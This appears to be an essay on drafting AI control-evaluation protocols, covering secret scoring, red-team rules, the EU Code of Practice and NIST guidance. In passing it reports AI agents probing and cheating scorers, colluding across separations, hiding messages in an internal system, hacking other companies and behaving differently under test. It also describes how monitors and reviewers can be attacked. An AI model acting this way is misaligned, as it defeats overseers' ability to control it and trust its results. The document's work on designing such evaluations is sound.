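Secrecy can be useful even when an evaluator can measure everything, because it can stop people from concentrating on whatever is easiest. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict the questions.

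In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a balance between two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier for that worker. Pay rises in proportion to the measured results. If both tasks pay the same, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if the employer knew which it was. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help, because the worker will pick the one that pays more for the easy task. They prove that no menu of published contracts with proportional pay can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

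The employer can instead choose at random between two pay formulas that favour different tasks. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which formula will apply has a reason to do some of each task.

Suppose a contractor has 12 days to look for weaknesses in two areas, a monitor and the work of the human reviewers behind it. The contractor finds one weakness a day in the more familiar area and one every 1.2 days in the other. If every finding earns the same fee, the contractor will spend all 12 days on the familiar area. If the evaluator instead pays for only one area, chosen by a coin toss after the test, that plan gives an even chance of payment for 12 findings or none, an average of 6. Spending six days on each area guarantees payment for 5 or 6 findings, an average of 5.5. A contractor who dislikes risk will accept the slightly lower average and cover both. If each finding in the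 unfamiliar area took three days, splitting the time equally would earn payment for 6 or 2 findings, an average of only 4, and betting on the familiar area would be more tempting.

The drawback is that the contractor will want a higher fee for taking the risk. Ederer and colleagues found that published weights are better if the worker has no private knowledge, hardly minds risk, or works for an employer who has little need for balance. Secret weights are better in three situations:

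- The worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.
- The worker strongly dislikes risk, and the employer can measure results accurately.
- Measurement errors are small or tend to affect both tasks alike, so basing pay on both would do little to even out bad luck.

These results apply only to simple pay formulas. In principle, a more complicated published contract could do better than the lottery, but workers might not understand it.

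An evaluator can make a model cover both areas without a lottery by assigning half the runs to each. It is also unclear whether models avoid risk as the theory requires. In the ExploitGym incident, METR found that some agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Ederer and colleagues note that some legal scholars defend vague standards because vagueness reduces gaming. But an evaluator can create uncertainty without a vague standard by using a lottery whose terms it fixes beforehand.

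### Separate instructions for the scorer

A protocol can also give the tested party firm limits while leaving the scorer more discretion. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguished conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell judges and other officials how to decide cases. He used the term "acoustic separation" for an imagined world in which the public and the officials sit in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules.

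One of his examples is duress, the defence that a person committed a crime because of a threat. People who know about the defence may give in to threats more readily, but abolishing it would mean punishing people for yielding to pressure that might have overcome the judge too. With acoustic separation, the public would hear only that the crime is forbidden, while judges would hear that they should not punish anyone who acted under duress. The law could then deter crime and still be merciful.

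Evaluators could use the same separation for forbidden attacks. Suppose the evaluator tells the red team only that it may make five attempts per task, but instructs the scorer to count a later success if the same attack would have worked in deployment. The red team then has no reason to exceed the limit, and the evaluator keeps the evidence if the red team exceeds it anyway. This is consistent with CAISI's advice if the evaluator enforces the limit, for example by ending the run or withholding payment, and uses its discretion only to decide what the attack shows about the safeguards.

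Dan-Cohen observes that people are unlikely to complain when a hidden decision rule is more lenient than the published conduct rule. This defence of hidden rules is incomplete in a control evaluation, because leniency towards the red team makes the developer's result worse. The developer should therefore know the scorer's instructions before the test. But a developer who also employs the red team may pass them on, and they would then no longer be hidden from the red team.

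In *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, Singer (1986) argued that acoustic separation is both unjust and counterproductive. He compared it with Soviet law, where vague offences such as "parasitism" existed alongside unpublished court decisions. He also pointed out that some people who learn of an exemption will pretend to qualify for it. A red team that learned that the scorer excuses breaches on broken tasks might falsely claim that its tasks were broken.

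Vague conduct rules suit a control evaluation less well than they suit criminal law. According to Singer, Dan-Cohen used the term "safe-siding" for staying well away from anything a vague law might cover. A legislature may welcome this if it keeps people away from conduct that is nearly criminal. An evaluator usually wants the red team to try everything up to the limit, so the limit has to be clear even if the scorer's instructions are secret.

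### Leaks and guesses

Dan-Cohen acknowledged that people might work out the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. A red team can do this quickly if it gets a result after every run. If it suspects that the scorer is using one of 32 checks, and each result rules out half of those remaining, it needs five runs to identify the check. Withholding results until the series is over prevents this, but a developer that reuses the checks while training a model may still teach the model to pass them.

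Publication is harder to avoid, because readers need to know how an evaluator reached its result. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which suggests that the benchmark was in their training data. NIST (2026) describes a new testing programme with common metrics and scoring but test data that developers can't see. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. Evaluators could also publish their hidden checks after retiring them, which would let readers examine old results without helping anyone pass the next test.

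Secrecy also gives the tested party a reason to investigate the scorer. The ExploitGym agents did so after guessing incorrectly, based on a published paper, how the scorer worked. Telling them how it worked would have made cheating easier, because it checked only the flag. A secret check therefore needs to be protected from the agents and hard to pass dishonestly even if they discover it.

### What to tell a human red team and a model

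A human red team needs to know every limit in advance. Its members may lose their fee or face legal trouble if they attack something outside the authorised target, and they can't agree to limits they haven't seen. They should also know which breaches will end the test or lead to a penalty, and which results count as success. The evaluator can still withhold some details, such as which transcripts it will examine most closely and whether a forbidden attack will count as evidence about the safeguards.

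A model has no fee or legal position to protect, so the main reason to tell it the rules is to improve the quality of the result. It should know the limits and the criterion for success, because a red-team model that misunderstands its goal may fail even when the safeguards are weak. The evaluator can withhold the judge's detailed instructions and the checks for tampering, since an honest attack doesn't require knowing them.

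Whether the model should know about the monitor is a separate question, because the monitor is a safeguard that will also be present in deployment. If a deployed model could learn how the monitor works, perhaps from published research, the red-team model should have the same information. Otherwise the test measures how well the safeguards work against an attacker that knows less than a deployed model could.

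A model that is told how it is scored also learns that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour even if the description adds no new rules. This matters little for a model that already knows it is playing the red team. In a test of whether a model breaks rules during ordinary work, the evaluator should state the limits as an employer would and not mention the scorer in the instructions.

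## How can developers and evaluators exploit the wording?

People can exploit a protocol's wording, just as models can. A developer may want a result that allows it to release a product, and an evaluator may want to be invited back. In a well-documented case, a car company gamed an official test.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

American regulators test the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, where each car runs on rollers through a schedule of speeds. The test is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because regulators fix the schedule and the pollution limits beforehand. Manufacturers all face the same test, which makes results comparable, but they also know what it looks like.

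EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB, covers four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the laboratory test had missed the problem for years.

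The Clean Air Act also contains an open-ended ban on "defeat devices", which the regulations define roughly as design features that make emissions controls less effective in normal driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine. Regulators therefore didn't need to have foreseen Volkswagen's software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers measured raised emissions from both older and newer cars, which cleaned their exhaust in different ways. A rule describing how a company might switch off the older system could have missed the newer one.

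But the ban was in force the whole time and did not reveal the software, because regulators could not apply it to something they had not seen. DieselNet traces the discovery to evidence from outside the laboratory, a 2014 study by a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation that cast doubt on how clean Volkswagen's diesels were in everyday driving. American and Californian regulators then found the software.

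| Clause or test | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions limit in a fixed laboratory test (rule) | Cars that could not meet the limit even in the test | Cars that met the limit only in the test |
| Ban on defeat devices (standard) | The software, once investigators knew about it | The software, while regulators relied on laboratory results |
| Measurements of cars in use | The gap between the laboratory and the road | The cause of the gap, and whether it had a lawful excuse |

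Regulators responded by changing the tests. The EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The road test is still a rule with numerical limits, but traffic and weather vary, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to a single driving schedule.

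An AI evaluation differs from the Volkswagen case in two ways. The researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without its permission, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Also, somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. A gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use is therefore good evidence that the test is misleading, but weaker evidence that the developer cheated.

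### Staying below a known threshold

Suppose a protocol requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A developer could lower its model's score by training it to refuse tasks like those in the test, but the model could still do closely related ones and would be almost as dangerous as before.

An easier way is to test the model half-heartedly. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". It can involve better prompts, more tools, more computing time or additional training. If a model has a 15 per cent chance of solving each task in a single attempt, its score is far below the threshold. With five independent attempts at each task, it would solve about 56 per cent of them, which is above the threshold. A developer could truthfully report the first figure, even though a real attacker could try again.

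There is little public evidence that developers deliberately keep their models' scores below safety thresholds, partly because outsiders seldom know how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. Inflated scores, as with IQuest-Coder-V1's copied fixes, are better documented because developers benefit from high benchmark scores and other people can rerun the benchmarks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about elicitation with the EU's expectations. The measures it notes include flexible computing limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on weapons-related knowledge. Such a comparison can show that a company reported some effort, but not that the effort was sufficient.

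A protocol could set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum computing budget. That would make weak effort easier to prove, but the developer would have no reason to exceed those minimums, even if the model's score was still rising at that point.

### Judging one's own work adequate

A standard such as "adequate elicitation" would require the developer to continue in that case. But the developer is usually the first to decide what is adequate, and may decide that two weeks of testing are enough because the product launches in two weeks. Korobkin's work on self-serving bias suggests that the developer's staff might sincerely believe this. A regulator that disagrees after the launch has to consider the disruption of withdrawing a product people already use, which is much like the adjustment cost in the model by Kotowski and colleagues.

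Companies can also exploit vague promises. In July 2023 many leading AI companies promised at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that some companies paid researchers who found security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety. A company that rewarded only security research could still say it had kept its promise.

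The same companies also relied on firm rules. Stanford HAI reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, even to assess threats to national security, and researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Such a ban is over-inclusive because it covers researchers as well as the attackers it targets. Stanford HAI proposes a "safe harbour" for good-faith research, which would add a standard as an exception to the rule. Somebody would have to decide who was acting in good faith, and a developer that made this decision alone could still exclude its critics.

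### What outside evaluators may examine and publish

Developers can also control an evaluation by setting the terms of outsiders' access. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI limited the scope to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had described both in a public talk, but METR did not check OpenAI's account.

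OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see what OpenAI removed.

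Flexible terms also helped METR. It planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited its investigators back twice, and they spent six days there in total. On the last visit, they received a more complete set of transcripts, after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier data. A contract that fixed the dates and data in advance might have made the extra visits and transcripts harder to arrange.

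Evaluators have interests too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A less candid evaluator could use an open standard to soften a result without saying anything false, for instance by calling a weakness "moderate" instead of "serious". An evaluator that also sells safeguards might prefer the stronger word. A severity scale fixed in advance would make it harder for either evaluator to choose the word that suits its interests.

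### Starting with principles

Regulators face a similar choice in deciding how to control developers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles, such as a requirement that advanced AI systems be "safe and secure". Such a principle is close to a standard. A corresponding rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol.

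Like the legal economists, Schuett and colleagues expect detailed rules to go out of date quickly. They add that rules encourage box-ticking, and that principles suit cases where the regulator does not know exactly what conduct would serve its aim. They therefore want regulators to start with principles and a few rules, then add more rules as knowledge grows. In the meantime, they say, regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity.

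This advice depends on seven assumptions. If they are wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better. Events since 2024 bear on each of them:

- Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. The Hugging Face attack supports this assumption, since it involved cooperation among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.
- Many safety practices are still new. This remains largely true, as BenchJack's success against ten popular benchmarks suggests. But a few practices, such as running coding tests offline, are settled enough to be rules.
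- Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. The evidence is mixed. CAISI's transcript-search tool and BenchJack both came from outside the companies. Developers keep their advantage when the work requires unreleased models or internal logs.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The terms of service that Stanford HAI criticised fit this assumption. OpenAI's invitation to METR shows that the two can sometimes coincide.
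- Regulators have limited expertise and information. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU's AI Office has since demanded information from developers, opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports.
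- Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. It is too early to tell. The AI Office sent its requests to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and judging each reply on its merits takes time.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed an EU code full of open-ended terms, so they evidently accept some. They may also benefit from it if they can later dispute what the terms mean.

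The shortage of staff matters most, because it weakens Schuett and colleagues' advice even though they assumed there would be one. A regulator with little expertise would struggle to write detailed rules, which is a reason to prefer principles. But principles without close oversight leave developers to judge themselves. A small regulator might therefore do better with early rules on things it can easily check, such as which records a developer must hand over, while leaving the choice of tests open.

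### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. A code published in July 2025 gives these developers one way to show that they comply, though they may use others. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

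The drafters moved away from numerical targets. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mostly follows the approach that Schuett and colleagues had recommended. Markus Anderljung, one of those colleagues, was a vice-chair of the drafting groups. The table below classifies the main clauses on model evaluation.

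| Clause | What a developer must do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", including open-ended testing | Standard |
| Appendix 3.1 | Make sure that results are accurate, hold outside the test and can be reproduced | Standard |
| Appendix 3.2 | Minimise weak elicitation and deception by the model, and at least match the elicitation skill of likely misusers | Standard with a minimum |
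| Appendix 3.3 | Test safety measures under attack, in as much depth as the decision on risk requires | Standard |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluation teams adequate access, time, computing power and staff | Standard, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests |
| Appendix 3.5 | Use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Rule, but the exemptions need judgement |
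| Measure 3.5 | Give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release, with an exemption for similarly safe models | Mostly a standard |
| Measure 3.5 | Delay evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases | Rule with a standard as its exception |
| Measure 4.1 | Define measurable levels of risk and add an appropriate safety margin | Rules that the developer writes, plus a standard |
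| Measure 7.3 | Report all relevant results and how they were scored, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Rule for the number of samples, standard for relevance |
| Measure 7.4 | Supply available reports from outside evaluators, or justify not using any | Rule, but the justification needs judgement |

Appendix 3.3 of the code comes closest to requiring a control evaluation. Developers have to consider whether anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted their safety measures. The code also includes loss of control among the risks they must assess and counts AI models as possible insider threats. But the appendix doesn't specify a method, so a developer could test its safeguards only against human attackers and argue that this was enough.

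The code tries to prevent creative compliance by telling readers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for that purpose. But under Measure 4.1, developers choose the risk levels that trigger action. Interpreting the code by its purpose can correct an evasive use of a threshold more easily than it can replace a threshold that the developer set too high.

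### Gaps in the Code's wording

The exemptions from outside evaluation leave the most room for exploitation. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, but the developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. The new model can then become the reference for the next one if the developer completes its own full assessment, finds the risks acceptable and reports to the AI Office.

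Suppose a developer releases ten successors to a model that outsiders have tested, each scoring two points higher than the model before it. If the developer treats every increase as minor, and so exempt from outside evaluation, the tenth successor will score 20 points higher than the original without outsiders having tested any of the ten. Nothing suggests that a developer has done this, and someone who reads the rule according to its purpose would compare the tenth model with the original, but they would first have to notice the pattern. Weak elicitation makes that less likely because it lowers a model's measured score, which can qualify the model for the exemption and keep out the evaluators who might have found that the elicitation was weak.

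The second exemption applies if a developer searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient effort. A developer could make such a call but offer terms that few evaluators would accept. It would still have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk, but it could choose how much to allow. The first draft simply promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. That wording was vaguer, but it did not specify a way to proceed without evaluators.

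Even the firm rules may provide little evidence. If a model cheated in 5 per cent of the runs in an evaluation, five random samples would have only a 23 per cent chance of including a run with cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 60 would raise the chance to 95 per cent. The developer must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the developer decides which runs qualify.

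The 30-day limit on delaying publication might not have prevented the terms that METR accepted. A developer could argue that removing confidential passages is different from blocking publication. If the limit is interpreted according to its purpose, it should at least stop a developer from redacting the main finding, but which other redactions it rules out would be a matter of judgement.

### Enforcement in late 2026

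On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

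The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

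By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the Act's reach may be hard to settle. One of the models involved was internal to OpenAI, and the code requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". During development, the code allows lighter evaluations that don't have to meet the detailed requirements in Appendix 3. A developer could therefore argue that a model used only inside the company does not yet need the full assessment. But the code's stated purpose supports a broader reading, and several clauses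 also cover the "use" of a model, which the code defines to include use by the developer.

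## How can a protocol combine rules and standards?

The EU's code mixes rules and standards from clause to clause, and a protocol for a single test can do the same. Choosing between a rule and a standard is easier one clause at a time, because a clause that protects outsiders and a clause that defines success fail in different ways. CAISI had to fix two clauses in its instructions for CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which some models crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

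### CAISI's new CVE-Bench instructions

The old instructions were over-inclusive about outside information and under-inclusive about the route to the result. The table compares the old wording with the new wording CAISI published.

| Subject | Old instructions | New instructions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the target | Off limits, because models could use only what CAISI provided | Models may download and inspect it | Lifts an over-inclusive ban |
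| Details of the vulnerability | No looking up exploits or further details on the internet | No looking up analyses or exploit code on the internet or through any tool | Closes a possible gap for tools other than web search |
| Route to the result | No requirement | Models must exploit the named vulnerability | Closes the loophole that let a crash count |
| Consequence of a breach | A model that looks up exploits will "fail the interview" | A model that causes the outcome by another route ends the task but fails | Tells the model how the scorer will treat a shortcut |
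| Machines | Only those provided | Not mentioned in the rewritten rule | Leaves this limit to another clause |

CAISI found that the new prompts reduced false positives in its transcript review, although it gives no figure and changed the prompts for several benchmarks. The old ban probably caused some of the false positives, because a reviewing model that took it literally would flag any download of source code. CAISI also started putting its rules in clearly labelled blocks, separate from hints, which should help a model tell orders from advice.

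Someone still has to interpret the new rule. It lets the model inspect the source code but forbids it to look up detailed analyses. Suppose the code comes with the developers' notes on how they fixed the vulnerability. The rule doesn't make clear whether the model may read them. A sentence stating the test's purpose could settle this. If the test is meant to show whether a model can work out an attack from the description it receives, the notes are off limits.

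### What official guidance covers

NIST's 2008 guide to security testing is most useful for its advice on what testers are authorised to do and who can change that. NIST tells organisations to list the systems that testers may attack and, in an "exclude list", those they may not. The plan should describe prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". Testers may depart from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the plan or the person in command. If they are unsure about the scope, they should discuss it with the organisation's contact person. In the guide's template, NIST also asks for criteria for halting the test and a process for resuming it.

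The template has no section on scoring. A company that hires security testers mainly wants to know which weaknesses to fix, and a weakness is worth fixing even if the testers found it in an unusual way. A control evaluation usually also produces a success rate, so its protocol has to define which successes count.

Two newer documents cover measurement. CAISI's draft benchmark guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, builds on that draft. It names three aims for a protocol: comparable results, conditions close to real use, and a manageable amount of work. NAAIMES wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare, but prompts can differ if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance.

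Neither document was written for control evaluations. CAISI limited its draft to automated benchmarks and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Besides red-team and agent tests, NAAIMES leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field of evaluation and to address tests used for certification. NIST's next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American agencies now use for advanced AI.)

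In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on containing agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models. The guidance is voluntary, and none of its ten practices concerns scoring.

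The three agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident partly by a standard. The definition includes significant actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies", as long as nobody instructed the agent to take them. A red-team model that attacks the monitor as instructed therefore doesn't cause an incident, but it may cause one if it then attacks something else. The protocol's target clause determines which actions count as instructed.

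### A form for each clause

None of these documents covers a whole control evaluation, so the table below is a proposal. Its wordings are invented for a test of the coding assistant discussed earlier, which is overseen by a monitor and human reviewers.

| Clause | Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Rule | The evaluator and the owners of all listed systems sign before the first run. Only they can permit a departure, in writing. |
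| Target | Rule | The red team may attack the monitor, its log and the review queue. Everything else is off limits, including the transcript and all outside systems. |
| Threat assumed | Rule | The red-team model receives the published description of the monitor but not the monitor's prompt. |
| Permitted actions | Standard | Within the target, the red team may use any attack that the deployed assistant could realistically attempt. |
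| Resources | Rule with a broad definition | The red team gets five attempts per task. Anything that reveals how the monitor would respond to an action is an attempt. |
| Success | Fixed check, then a standard | A program checks whether the harmful task is complete. Reviewers then decide whether the same route would work in the deployment. |
| Halting | Rule, with discretion to stop sooner | Any contact with an outside system ends the run. The duty officer may also stop a run for any other reason. |
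| Use of the result | Rule | The result will inform the decision to release the assistant. |
| Purpose | Standard, for gaps only | The test should show whether the monitor and the reviewers together stop harmful actions. Reviewers rely on this where no other clause decides the case. |

Authorisation, forbidden targets and halting need rules because mistakes there can hurt people who never agreed to the test, and a ruling afterwards can't undo the harm. These rules will exclude some realistic attacks, but the evaluator can make up part of the loss by using simulated targets. A precise boundary also helps the red team. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center (TAIRC), argues that such a boundary lets a creative tester attack aggressively without improvising the limits.

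The halting clause is designed to make stopping a run easier than resuming it. Stopping a run unnecessarily wastes some computing time, while letting a dangerous one continue may damage somebody else's system, so one person should be able to stop a run without giving a reason. Resuming should require written approval. NIST notes that testers often suspend only the work on the systems involved in an incident. A wider stop is safer with AI agents that may be communicating with one another, as they did in July 2026. The essay also raises the question of whether this clause should let testers keep exploring a severe weakness once they have confirmed it or require them to preserve the evidence and wait.

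For permitted actions, a standard works better because a list could include only attacks that the drafter had already imagined. The TAIRC essay recommends that rules of engagement fix the target, the authority, the safety limits and the evidence to keep, and leave the method open. This answers most of the objection that any detailed rules make a red team predictable. A developer could still dismiss an embarrassing attack as unrealistic, so the protocol should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to discard a successful attack, as Britain's tax rule puts it on officials who allege abuse.

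The fixed check in the success clause saves reviewers from reading every failed run closely. It should also flag near misses for them, or they would never hear of a team that copied out nine-tenths of a model's weights.

### Barriers behind the instructions

An instruction works only if the tested party follows it, and even the harshest warning that Kouremetis and colleagues tried did not end cheating. A technical barrier enforces a rule without relying on compliance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers use both, by telling agents the task's scope and rules of engagement, restricting network access, if possible to a strict list of approved addresses, and having a way to terminate agents quickly. The agencies also advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

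A barrier, like a written rule, can be over-inclusive. CAISI takes its coding evaluations fully offline, but to avoid this problem in its cyber evaluations, it lets models install software and visit specific approved sites. In a control evaluation, a barrier that removes a tool the deployed assistant would have can hide a weakness, as an over-broad ban can.

Barriers can also be under-inclusive, because an agent may misuse a service it is allowed to reach. For example, OpenAI's models passed messages through an internal software management system.

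A barrier also hides whether the model would have obeyed the rule. An evaluator can recover some of that information by recording blocked attempts. CAISI plans to keep monitoring models' attempts to use the internet, so that it can check whether its restrictions are well chosen.

The red team still needs written instructions, because a model told to defeat the safeguards may mistake the barriers that contain the test for safeguards it should attack. If the deployment's own network filter is part of the target, the evaluator should put a second barrier behind it and list that barrier as off limits. Without the second barrier, a successful attack on the filter would be both a useful finding and a security incident. The three agencies recommend testing control measures with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only if out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

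### Turning rulings into rules

Each ruling on a disputed run can save work for the next reviewer if somebody records it properly. The record should contain the clause, what the red team did, the ruling, the fact that decided it and the version of the protocol. Some evidence from capability tests suggests that examples help. CAISI's reviewing models performed best when they had concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag, and CAISI recommends storing human reviewers' decisions to check the system later.

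An evaluator can supply some examples before the first dispute. According to the TAIRC essay, NIST gave the 51 red teamers in a pilot exercise definitions and examples of the information that the tested applications were supposed to protect.

If the same question keeps coming up, writing a rule will eventually take less work than ruling on it each time, as the break-even formula predicts. Suppose reviewers have ruled several times that overloading the human reviewer counts as a success if reviewers in the deployment would be just as overloaded. The protocol's next version could state that overloading attacks count and require the evaluator to staff the test at the ratio planned for the deployment. Reviewers ruling on an attack would then no longer have to guess how a better-staffed team would have coped.

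A new rule should be based on whichever fact decided the earlier cases. A rule that instead banned more than 20 alerts an hour would still let the red team send 19. The British government made the same mistake in the amendment that firms avoided by paying bonuses in fine wine.

Neither the developer nor the red team should decide disputed runs, because each has an interest in the outcome. Both can submit arguments to two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers should rule on the conduct before they learn whether the attack succeeded. To judge whether a route would exist in the deployment, they often need facts that only the developer has, and they should ask for those facts in writing. The TAIRC essay adds that the protocol should disclose who selected and pays the evaluators, who controls publication, and how disagreements are settled.

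Precedents can also favour a developer that takes part in every test, because it has more reason than a contractor hired for a single test to fight for a ruling that will help it next year. Reviewers should therefore be free to depart from an earlier ruling if they explain why, and a ruling should lapse when a change in the deployment affects the fact that decided it.

The protocol's maintainers should normally save new rules for the next version, but a ban that protects outsiders should take effect at once.

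A control evaluation needs a record of changes to the protocol between versions and of departures from it during a test. Other fields have simple ways of recording both. The US General Services Administration (GSA) keeps a log in its guide to security testing, *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022), which lists each change, the reason for it and the pages affected. An entry from December 2015, for example, covers changes to the rules-of-engagement template. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a procedure for preregistering AI evaluation plans, requires evaluators to document and explain any departure from the plan in their final report.

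### Comparing results across versions

A reader comparing this year's result with last year's needs to know whether the protocol changed. NAAIMES recommends consistent version numbers for evaluation code, such as a three-part number in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions and adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. The same system would suit a protocol. A new definition of success would change the first number, while adding an address to a list of approved sites might change only the second.

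If only the scoring has changed, the evaluator can rescore the old transcripts. Suppose the safeguards held in 80 of 100 runs under version 1, and a new release's safeguards held in 70 of 100 under version 2. If rescoring the old transcripts under version 2 gives 74, the new scoring accounts for six points of the ten-point fall. The other four could easily be due to chance, given so few runs, or to a more capable red team.

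Rescoring doesn't work if the new version changes what the red team may do. If last year's version banned the red team from using source code, the old transcripts don't show what the team would have done with that code. The evaluator then has to run the same red-team model against the same safeguards under both versions, at least on a sample of tasks, to measure the effect of the change.

An evaluator who redrafts the success clause while looking at the final results could keep redrafting until the figure looked right. NAAIMES warns about a similar mistake with prompts and recommends tuning them on different test items from those used for the reported result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. Drafters can take the same precaution by revising the clauses on pilot runs and freezing the wording before the final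 runs.

### Complexity, vague purposes and slow rulings

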